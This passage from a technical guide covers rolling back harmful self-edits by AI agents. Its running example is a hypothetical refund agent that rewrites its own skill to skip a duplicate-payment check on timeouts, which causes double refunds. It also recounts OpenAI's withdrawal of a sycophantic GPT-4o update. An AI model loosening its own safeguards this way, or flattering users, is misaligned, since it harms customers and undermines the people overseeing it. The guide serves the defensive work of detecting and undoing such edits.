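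The shop can also require a lesson to appear on several different days before it becomes a rule. Tuesday's 25 timeouts during the outage would then count as one piece of evidence, and the line would need evidence from other days too. *FilingLoop* (2026), which tests agents that review company disclosures, uses a related safeguard. It freezes the agents' skills during each batch of at most 16 tasks and never includes the same company twice in a batch, so no company can supply most of the evidence for an update.

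## Returning to a known-good version

Some bad edits will get past any review, and the shop then has to remove them. *Rollback* means making an earlier version active again. The shop needs a *known-good version* to return to, one whose behavior somebody has checked and found acceptable. The version just before the latest edit doesn't automatically qualify, because it may contain an older, unnoticed mistake. A version can also stop being good without any change to its text. If the shop has switched to a new model since October, it should rerun its tests on the old skill before relying on it.

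### One edit or the whole store

Suppose the refund agent makes four edits in one week:

| Day | Edit | File |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Adds "If the duplicate-payment check times out, continue." | Refund skill |
| Wednesday | Adds "Refund gift-card orders as store credit." | Refund skill |
| Thursday | Changes Tuesday's line to "If the duplicate-payment check or the order lookup times out, continue." | Refund skill |
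| Friday | Adds "List refunds made without a check in unchecked.md." | Memory note |

The following week, an employee traces a double payment to Tuesday's edit. The shop can undo that edit alone or restore the whole store to its state before Tuesday.

If the employee reverts only Tuesday's commit, Git reports a conflict, because Thursday's edit changed the line that Tuesday's edit added. The employee then has to decide whether the agent may still continue after a failed order lookup. Friday's note is in another file, so it causes no conflict, and the agent would keep reading a note that treats refunds without a check as normal.

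Restoring the whole store removes all three bad edits, but also the rule about gift cards. Restoring an older version loses more good edits. If the agent makes five edits a day and one in fifty is bad, restoring the version from 30 days ago discards about 147 good edits to remove three bad ones. An employee could review all 150 again and put the good ones back, but at six minutes each that would take 15 hours.

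*EvoUndo* (2026) describes an experiment with 300 tasks in which a system had to undo one change to the software around an agent's model while keeping a later, legitimate change to it. Restoring the full earlier state always failed because it erased the later change too. Methods that undid only the first change did worse when both changes affected the same part of the software.

For agent memory, *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a middle course. Once someone identifies a faulty note, the method traces everything the agent derived from it, keeps whatever has independent support, and reruns only the affected steps. It quarantines the faulty note so that people can still read it but the agent can't. In the shop, the method would keep the gift-card rule because it doesn't depend on the outage, and would consider removing Thursday's and Friday's edits. The method needs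 links between notes, so its results depend on the quality of the shop's provenance records.

An edit is easiest to isolate before other edits are made on top of it. To measure how one edit affects later tasks, *EASE* (2026) restores the earlier version of only the skills that the edit changed. It excludes a skill from this test once a later edit has changed it. Tuesday's edit to the refund skill could have been tested this way for one day.

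Restoring one file may also not restore the agent's behavior. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers changed two sentences in an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. Its answers stayed almost as far from the original ones as before the restoration. The researchers hypothesize that the memories carried the change forward. The shop should therefore search the memory notes from the same period even when it undoes only one skill edit.

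### The two ways back in Hermes

Hermes has a separate mechanism for each kind of undo:

| | Snapshot | Ledger entry |
|---|---|---|
| When Hermes saves it | Before a pass that merges skills, or when the owner asks | At each change made through Hermes's own tools |
| What a rollback restores | All live skills | The files that one edit touched |
| What Hermes saves before the rollback | Another snapshot | Another ledger entry |
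| How long it lasts by default | Hermes keeps two snapshots | Until the ledger outgrows 5 MB and drops its oldest entries |

A snapshot is a compressed copy of the skills folder. It leaves out archived skills and the ledger so that a rollback never replaces them with older copies that lack recent entries. It also leaves out memory notes, so Friday's note would survive a rollback. Hermes takes automatic snapshots only if the owner turns on merging, which is off by default, but the owner can always restore a skill from the archive.

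When merging is on, Hermes takes a snapshot about once a week and keeps two, so the older one is one to two weeks old. This is enough to undo a bad merge noticed within days. If nobody noticed the timeout line for three months, both snapshots would contain it.

The ledger goes further back, but it restores whole files rather than individual lines. If the employee rolls back Tuesday's entry, Hermes restores the refund skill as it was before Tuesday, which also removes Wednesday's gift-card rule because it is in the same file. Git would have reported a conflict here, but Nous Research describes no such warning for the ledger. The employee can recover the gift-card rule from the safety entry, which contains the file as it was just before the rollback.

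The safety entry also makes the rollback reversible. Hermes stops a rollback of one edit if it can't save the current state first, whereas an ordinary edit goes through even if Hermes fails to record it. The ledger can restore a skill that the agent deleted outright, and it keeps a copy of any archived skill that the owner later purges.

An OpenClaw owner can reverse a learned change by pressing the Undo button, running a restore command with the skill's name, or typing "undo" in the conversation. Typing "undo" works well for a change the agent has just made, but it doesn't identify an older edit.

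### Describing the version in plain words

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, describe a system that lets a user ask for an older state without knowing its identifier. A shop employee might write, "Go back to before you started skipping the payment check." ChronoMem is an addition to Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source toolkit for building agents. It works in four steps:

1. Each time the agent writes to its memory, ChronoMem saves a snapshot of the whole memory and a short description of what changed.
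2. When a user asks for an undo, it searches these descriptions twice, once by keyword and once by meaning, and combines the two rankings.
3. A stronger model reorders the best candidates, and the system picks the top one.
4. It restores that snapshot and deletes all later versions.

In step 2, each version gets the score 1/(k + keyword rank) + 1/(k + meaning rank), where k is usually 60. A version that ranks first by keyword and third by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/63 ≈ 0.032. One that ranks first by keyword but fortieth by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/100 ≈ 0.026, so versions that do well in both searches tend to score higher.

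Su and colleagues adapted two existing tests of agent memory. LoCoMo consists of very long conversations spread over many sessions, and MemoryAgentBench gives an agent information piece by piece. In both, the agent first read the complete history, then received an undo request such as "go back to when X was true", without dates or version numbers. It then had to answer questions as if nothing had happened after the requested point.

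They first measured how often the system found the right version:

| Result | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| It picked exactly the right version | 20.5% | 33.4% |
| The right version was among its five best candidates | 38.9% | 60.2% |
| It picked a version at most two steps from the right one | 31.2% | 58.0% |

Without the reordering in step 3, it picked the right version 12.0% and 24.3% of the time. The paper reports 39.4% exact matches on MemoryAgentBench in its text but 33.4% in its results table.

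The second part of the experiment compared ChronoMem with three ways of imitating a rollback. "Instruction only" told the model to go back but left its memory unchanged. "Full history" put the entire record in the prompt and told the model to ignore everything after the chosen point. "Similarity search" gave the model the stored passages closest to the question. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model:

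| Method | LoCoMo questions (F1) | LoCoMo summaries (ROUGE-1) | MemoryAgentBench questions (accuracy) | MemoryAgentBench summaries (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.3% | 0.10 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Full history | 19.3% | 0.17 | 21.3% | 8.0% |
| Similarity search | 28.9% | 0.21 | 35.5% | 3.0% |
| ChronoMem | 36.1% | 0.25 | 53.8% | 13.0% |

F1 and ROUGE-1 measure how closely an answer or summary matches a reference text. ChronoMem also came first on all four measures with two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Su and colleagues conclude that an agent can't reliably disregard what it has seen when told to, so the system has to remove the later material from the agent's memory. The results support this for small models, but the study didn't test larger ones, which may be better at ignoring later material.

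Two missing measurements make the results harder to interpret. The researchers don't report how ChronoMem performs when it receives the correct version, so it's unclear how much its frequent wrong picks hurt its performance. They also don't report how often an answer used information from after the chosen point.

The paper acknowledges other limits. Its undo requests were built from the tests' own annotations, and real users' requests may be vaguer. It didn't test many users writing at once, and the database that stores the snapshots accepts only one writer at a time. The history is a single line without branches, so a rollback discards everything after the chosen version.

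That last limit matters because the system usually picks the wrong version. Su and colleagues don't describe a command for restoring the discarded versions, so the shop could lose weeks of good lessons to a mistaken undo. It would be safer to show an employee the five best candidates with their diffs, and to save the current state first, as Hermes does.

### Finding the bad edit by halving the history

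Often a team knows that the agent has become worse but not which edit is responsible. If it has a known-good version, it can search for the edit by *bisection*, for which Git has a built-in command. The team tests the version halfway between the known-good version and the current one. If that version fails, the fault came from its edit or an earlier one; if it passes, the fault came from a later one. Each test halves the number of edits left to check.

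Suppose the agent has saved 64 versions since the known-good one, and the bad edit came in version 41:

| Test | Version | Result | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Pass | 33 to 64 |
| 2 | 48 | Fail | 33 to 48 |
| 3 | 40 | Pass | 41 to 48 |
| 4 | 44 | Fail | 41 to 44 |
| 5 | 42 | Fail | 41 and 42 |
| 6 | 41 | Fail | 41 |

A binary search through 64 versions takes six tests because 2⁶ = 64, and doubling the history adds only one more test. *BISCEPTER* (2026) explains that this method assumes the history changes from good to bad only once. An agent can break this assumption by adding a bad line, removing it during a cleanup, and adding it again a week later.

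Bisection also assumes that the tests give correct results. *Time Travel* (2025) notes that unreliable tests remove the guarantee that the search ends at the right version, and tests of language models are often unreliable. If each test is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the time. Repeating each test and taking the majority result helps a lot:

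| Runs per version | Chance that one verdict is right | Total runs | Chance that all six verdicts are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 6 | 74% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 18 | 96% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 30 | 99% |

When the search ends, the shop can check its result by rerunning the test several times on only two versions, the one the search identified as the first bad one and the one just before it. If one test result in the search was wrong, it was always for one of those two versions. For example, if the first test wrongly fails version 32, the search continues only within versions 1 to 32, every version before 32 passes, and the search identifies version 32 as the first bad one. If the reruns give a different result for either version, the shop can repeat the search.

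A forced timeout is a good test here because the old and new refund skills respond so differently to it. A small general decline is much harder to trace. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 350 paired tasks per version, so comparing six versions with the known-good one takes about 2,450 runs, including those for the known-good version. Each bad version still has a 20% chance of passing. If three of the six are bad, as they would be if the fault came in version 39, the search detects all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If ten edits each lower the success rate by half a point, no single edit explains the decline, and restoring the whole store is the better option.

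The middle version isn't always the best one to test. BISCEPTER uses estimated probabilities to choose the next version. The shop could similarly begin with edits that mention payments. If it already suspects a particular line, it can find that line with a text search of the history, without running any tests.

### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI publicly rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff had trained the new version, so this was not a self-edit like the refund agent's change to a text file. But the company faced the same problems of noticing a fault and choosing a version to return to.

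According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the events ran as follows:

- **Thursday, April 24, and Friday, April 25:** OpenAI released the update to users.
- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

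The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

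Automated evaluations had looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive trial. The refund line could have passed a similar trial, since a customer who gets a quick refund is satisfied.

OpenAI noticed within days because a very large number of people use ChatGPT and many of them complained. The shop can't expect that kind of warning about double refunds.

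OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". But that version, from late March, was sycophantic too, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The March version had also brought gains in mathematics, science and coding, which OpenAI didn't want to lose by going back further. Each older version combined good and bad changes that OpenAI couldn't separate, so it returned to the previous version rather than to one known to be good.

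OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavior problems block a launch even when metrics look good, and to consider an early trial for volunteers. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Three months later, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that OpenAI now scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

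These are OpenAI's own measurements. An independent audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), also found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the chat interface and more likely to push back. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn.

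## What a rollback does not undo

When an employee restores the old refund skill, the timeout line disappears from the file. The shop may want any of three things from this rollback:

- The old text, meaning that the active file has the same hash as the known-good version.
- The old behavior, meaning that on the same tests the agent acts as it did before the edit.
- The old state of the world, meaning that customers, accounts and other systems are as they would have been without the edit.

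Rolling back a skill or self-edit restores its earlier text and often the agent's earlier behavior, but it never by itself reverses a payment or recalls an email already sent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, and its changes to the outside world, which a program can reverse only for some kinds of action.

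### Sessions that have already read the old text

After an agent loads a skill, the text usually stays in its context until the session ends. An agent that loaded the timeout line five minutes before the rollback can still follow it. This hardly matters in a short refund chat, but it matters more when a session stays open for weeks.

According to Anthropic, files in Claude's memory stores stay in sync across the sessions that share a store. A corrected file is therefore available to a running session, but the agent sees the correction only when it rereads the file, and the old text remains in its context even then. Developers also can't remove a store from a running session. The safest remedy is to end the session and start a new one.

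Some platforms can also rewind a session, as Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes for its Agent Development Kit. If a developer rewinds to before the second of a user's three requests, the kit undoes the second and third. It keeps both in the log for auditing but leaves them out of the model's context. The rewind doesn't restore values shared across a user's sessions or across the whole application, or anything in outside systems. It also updates the session's state, files and log in separate steps, so Google advises against rewinding a session that is in use. ChronoMem also leaves outside systems to the application.

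A rewind can cause a new mistake. If an employee rewinds a chat to a point before the agent paid a refund, the customer still has the money, but the agent no longer has a record of the payment. If the customer asks again and the duplicate check times out, the agent may pay a second time. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once.

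A payment tool can prevent duplicate refunds by requiring an identifier for each refund and ignoring requests whose identifier it has already processed. The identifier should come from the order, as in "refund for order 5512", because a rewound agent would generate a different random one. A shop that gives partial refunds would need one identifier per returned item. With this protection, the timeout line would have cost the shop little or nothing.

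### Indexes, caches and backups

If an agent searches its memory by meaning and nobody rebuilds the index after a rollback, a search may still return the withdrawn line. Applications also cache finished answers and tool results, so a customer could receive a reply that the agent wrote while following that line. The shop should rebuild the index, empty the caches, and then search for a phrase from the withdrawn line to confirm that it no longer comes back.

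Copies also remain in storage. According to *Forget the Lineage*, deleted rows stay in unused parts of the database file, vectors only marked as deleted stay in the index files, and backups still contain the deleted data. These copies don't affect the agent unless something reads them. But if a disk fails in March and the shop restores a backup from November, the timeout line comes back too.

### Lessons the agent wrote in the meantime

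The harder problem is everything the agent wrote while the bad skill was active. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. In the shop, it would work like this:

1. The timeout line leads the agent to pay refunds without a completed check.
2. The records of those chats show a timeout, a refund and a grateful customer.
3. A later review of the records produces a new rule, such as "Don't keep customers waiting for the payment check."

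Deleting the timeout line after step 2 doesn't prevent step 3, because the records stay unchanged. Any rules the agent has already derived from them also remain.

Wang and colleagues compared ways of storing experience by having three open models work through three sets of text-based tasks. In four comparisons, agents that wrote guidance for one task and then discarded it did better than agents that kept it for later, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Discarding guidance prevents its direct reuse, but a mistake can survive in the records the agent keeps of its runs.

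The evidence for the full cycle is weaker. In most of the six settings the researchers examined, rules with a harmful-looking ancestor more often looked harmful themselves. The researchers labeled a rule harmful-looking if agents did worse on tasks where they had retrieved it, but the agents may only have retrieved it for harder tasks. The researchers also lack the number of rules in each group, and they call the pattern an association rather than a cause.

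An earlier study shows how much depends on which runs an agent keeps. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to copy the outcome of a past run when the new task closely resembles it. The study compared a fixed memory of checked examples with two growing ones:

| Agent's task | Fixed memory | Adds every run | Adds only runs that match the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
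| Questions about health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Planning a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Detecting network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, and newer models may copy less blindly. The last column also depends on an answer key. The shop doesn't have one, because a double refund looks like a success when the chat ends. Deleting bad records afterwards also depends on judging them correctly. When an accurate judge decided which records had served the network agent badly, deleting them raised the agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. With a language model as the judge, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

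Leftover errors do the most harm when nothing contradicts them. In a test described in *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted wrong values in an agent's memory of long conversations, and 80% of them were still there at the end. The planted values raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the memory contained no other evidence, but by only 10 points when another record or an image supported the right answer. The test covered facts rather than rules, but the result is still a reason for the shop to keep its refund policy where the agent always reads it.

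Most memory systems don't clean up what they derived from a withdrawn source. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six of them after someone deleted or corrected a source, or a tool's interface changed. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items, such as summaries, cached outputs and skills, remained available to the agent. At least 92% of later actions still relied on outdated information.

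Their own system first withdraws everything derived from the source, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence and returns an item to use only after checking it. This reduces the share of outdated items to zero, which follows from the design as long as the system has a complete record of what was derived from what. But much of the derived material stays unavailable. On a set of tool-use tasks, the system produced a checked replacement for 22% of the items it classified as repairable after a deletion, and for 45% after a correction.

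A more selective repair keeps more but may leave some of the fault behind. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* tests a method that reruns only the steps a faulty note affected, using 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The method corrected the failed answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model directed the repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the model-directed repair. Both methods started with the faulty memory already identified, and identifying it is the part the shop would find hardest.

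The shop could break the cycle at step 2 by marking every chat in which the refund agent paid without a completed check and excluding those chats from all later learning.

### Copies in other agents

If the shop has recorded each copy and merge, it can find the other agents that have the line, but it can't always send them the restored file. The old skill can replace the wholesale agent's exact copy of the bad version. The email agent has a merged skill, and replacing that with the chat agent's old version would delete the email agent's own rules, so someone has to edit the merged skill by hand and test it again.

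The shop can also give all its agents a list of withdrawn hashes and have the skill loader refuse any file whose hash is on it. This catches an exact copy that nobody recorded, even one on a machine that was switched off during the rollback. Like a search by hash, it misses the merged skill.

### The old text under a new model

Restoring a skill's exact text may not restore the agent's behavior if the model has changed since. The old version of the refund skill relied on the model's unwritten habit of passing timeouts to a colleague, which another model may not share. With a new model, the agent might keep retrying, refuse the refund, or issue it without the check, as if the bad line were still there.

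Rolling back a skill does not undo changes to the tools it uses. If the refund tool switched from dollars to cents in November and an employee updated the skill to match, restoring the October version would remove that update, and the agent would underpay customers. Zhao and colleagues list such interface changes among the events that invalidate old procedures.

The cleanest remedy is to restore the whole release, including its model, tools and settings. That may be impossible if the provider has retired the model or a tool's old interface. In that case, the team has to rerun its tests on the restored skill, including a forced timeout, and add instructions to the skill for anything the old model did without being told.

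### Payments and compensating actions

Databases have long had to deal with actions that nobody can simply cancel. A database normally treats a group of changes as one transaction, and if something fails before the end, it discards all of them. This doesn't work for a process that takes hours or involves several companies, because other people see and use the early results. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the *saga* pattern, which *POLAR* (2026) traces through to current agent systems. A saga splits the process into small transactions that take effect at once, and pairs each with a *compensating action* that makes up for it. For a refund, the pairs might be:

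| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay the customer $40 | Collect $40 from the customer |
| 2. Mark the order as refunded | Mark the order as paid |
| 3. Email a confirmation | Email a correction |

If the refund turns out to be a mistake after step 3, the program runs the compensating actions from the bottom of the table to the top. Accountants similarly cancel a wrong payment with a second one in the opposite direction. This corrects the balance but leaves both entries on the books, just as a Git revert leaves the original commit in the history.

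These three actions differ in how fully anyone can undo them. The order status can return exactly to what it was, but collecting $40 depends on the customer, and a correction doesn't make anyone forget the first email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. Under that rule, most of the control over irreversible actions comes before they happen.

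Several research systems apply sagas to agents. SagaLLM has a language model work out the compensating actions when it plans a task, and STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions that an "undo agent" can reverse. Planarian, reviewed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), saves the agent's local state, records a compensating action for each remote change, and runs those actions during a rollback. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

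A compensating action can also go wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which presents a competing design, warns that SagaLLM relies on a model to find the inputs for the compensating calls, so the model could invent them. For example, an agent correcting an earlier error could collect $40 from the wrong customer. If the program crashes after collecting the money but before recording that it did, it may collect again unless the payment tool recognizes the repeated request.

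When several agents work at once, one agent's mistake may affect another's work before anyone rolls it back. For example, a chat agent mistakenly marks an order as refunded, so an email agent closes a complaint about the order. Reversing the refund should reopen the complaint, but a list of the chat agent's actions wouldn't include closing it.

There is little evidence on how well any of this works in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any rollback. RAC's evaluation could not use one benchmark to study side effects because the benchmark's queries only read data.

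Sagas also depend on someone noticing the failure soon. The timeout line causes no failure that a program would detect, so each double refund counts as a completed process. When the shop finds the problem weeks later, it has to identify the affected customers before it can compensate for anything.

### Records that have trained a model

If the shop uses its chat records to train a model, the bad rule can persist after it has been removed from every file. For example, the shop might train a small, cheap model on chats that ended with a satisfied customer, including some in which the agent skipped the duplicate check. Restoring the skill wouldn't change the new model's weights, and no text diff would show that the model had learned to skip the check.

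Before training, the shop can still remove those chats from the data. Afterwards, the reliable remedy is to retrain without them. Zhao and colleagues also repair trained skills with "unlearning" methods, which adjust a model's weights to suppress what it learned from some examples and preserve the rest. These methods require a record of which examples came from the bad source. Direct evidence about bad self-edits that reach a model through its training data seems to be lacking, so the size of this risk is uncertain.

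### Erasing private data from the history

Rollback depends on keeping old versions, but the law or a customer may require a business to destroy part of them. If an agent has saved a customer's address in a memory note, deleting the note isn't enough if its old versions remain, as they do in Claude's memory stores.

Redacting those versions removes their content but keeps the record of who changed the file and when. The store doesn't allow redaction of the current version of a live file, so the shop first has to save a version without the address, or delete the note, and then redact every earlier version that contained the address.

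The shop cannot roll back to a redacted version. If the known-good version of a note contains the address, the shop should save a cleaned copy, test it, and make that the known-good version. Erasure is harder in Git because each commit's identifier depends on the commits before it. Removing an address from an old commit changes the identifiers of that commit and every later one, so provenance records that cite the old identifiers no longer match.

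Full rollback can also bring back data that the shop has erased. A snapshot from before a customer's deletion request still contains the customer's address, and restoring the snapshot makes the address active again. The shop therefore needs to keep a list of deletions outside the snapshots and apply it after each restore. The list should identify files or records rather than repeat the private data. Even a hash can reveal something short, such as a phone number, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

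When a bad edit is withdrawn, it makes sense to take the text out of use but keep it for investigators. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a memory system called Kumiho that works this way. Kumiho keeps every revision but leaves outdated ones out of normal searches unless someone asks for them. But if the withdrawn text contains a customer's address, any version that someone can still retrieve is a failure.

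A model may also be able to work out the address from notes that don't contain it. *MemCut* (2026) measured how much of a deleted fact a model could still recover from the remaining memories. After cleanup, facts that depend on a chain of relations were the easiest to recover in 12 of 16 test configurations. The notes behind these facts name the right people and companies but share few words with the deletion request, so a search for things to delete may miss them. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, which counts derived messages as part of a deletion, reports a trade-off, because an agent that forgets more has less to work with.

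### The refund skill after 90 days

Suppose the shop discovers the double payments 90 days after the edit, and an employee restores the old skill. At about four timeouts a day, the chat agent has by then issued about 360 refunds without the duplicate check. Eighteen of them were double payments, which cost the shop $720.

| What the edit affected | After the employee restores the old skill | What the shop still has to do |
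|---|---|---|
| The skill file | Repaired | Nothing |
| New refund chats | Repaired if the model and tools are unchanged | Run the forced-timeout test |
| Chats open during the rollback | May still follow the line | End them, or pass them to an employee |
| The note about listing refunds made without a check | Still active | Delete the note, but keep the list |
| The wholesale agent's copy | Still active | Install the old skill there too |
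| The email agent's merged skill | Still active | Remove the line by hand and test the result |
| Records of the 360 chats | Still look like successes | Exclude them from later learning and training |
| 18 customers paid twice | Unchanged | Find them and decide whether to ask for the money |

The shop can find the 18 customers by rerunning the duplicate check on the 360 refunds, if its logs show which refunds lacked a completed check. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to the actions that need repair. Without such logs, the shop would have to check all 18,000 refund requests from the period. The agent's list in `unchecked.md` would help, but it starts three days after the edit, and the agent may have forgotten some entries. The refunds that the wholesale and email agents issued need the same search.

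The shop then has to decide whether to ask for the money back. Some customers will have spent it without noticing, and some may resent being asked to return it when the mistake was the shop's. If half of the 18 customers return it, the shop recovers $360, minus the cost of writing to all of them. It might reasonably write off the whole amount and only correct its accounts.

Restoring the old skill also brings back the gap that led to the edit. The skill has no instruction for a timeout, so at the next outage customers will wait and the colleague's queue will grow. An agent that can still edit its own skill may write the same line again, so the shop should add a rule for timeouts before it does.
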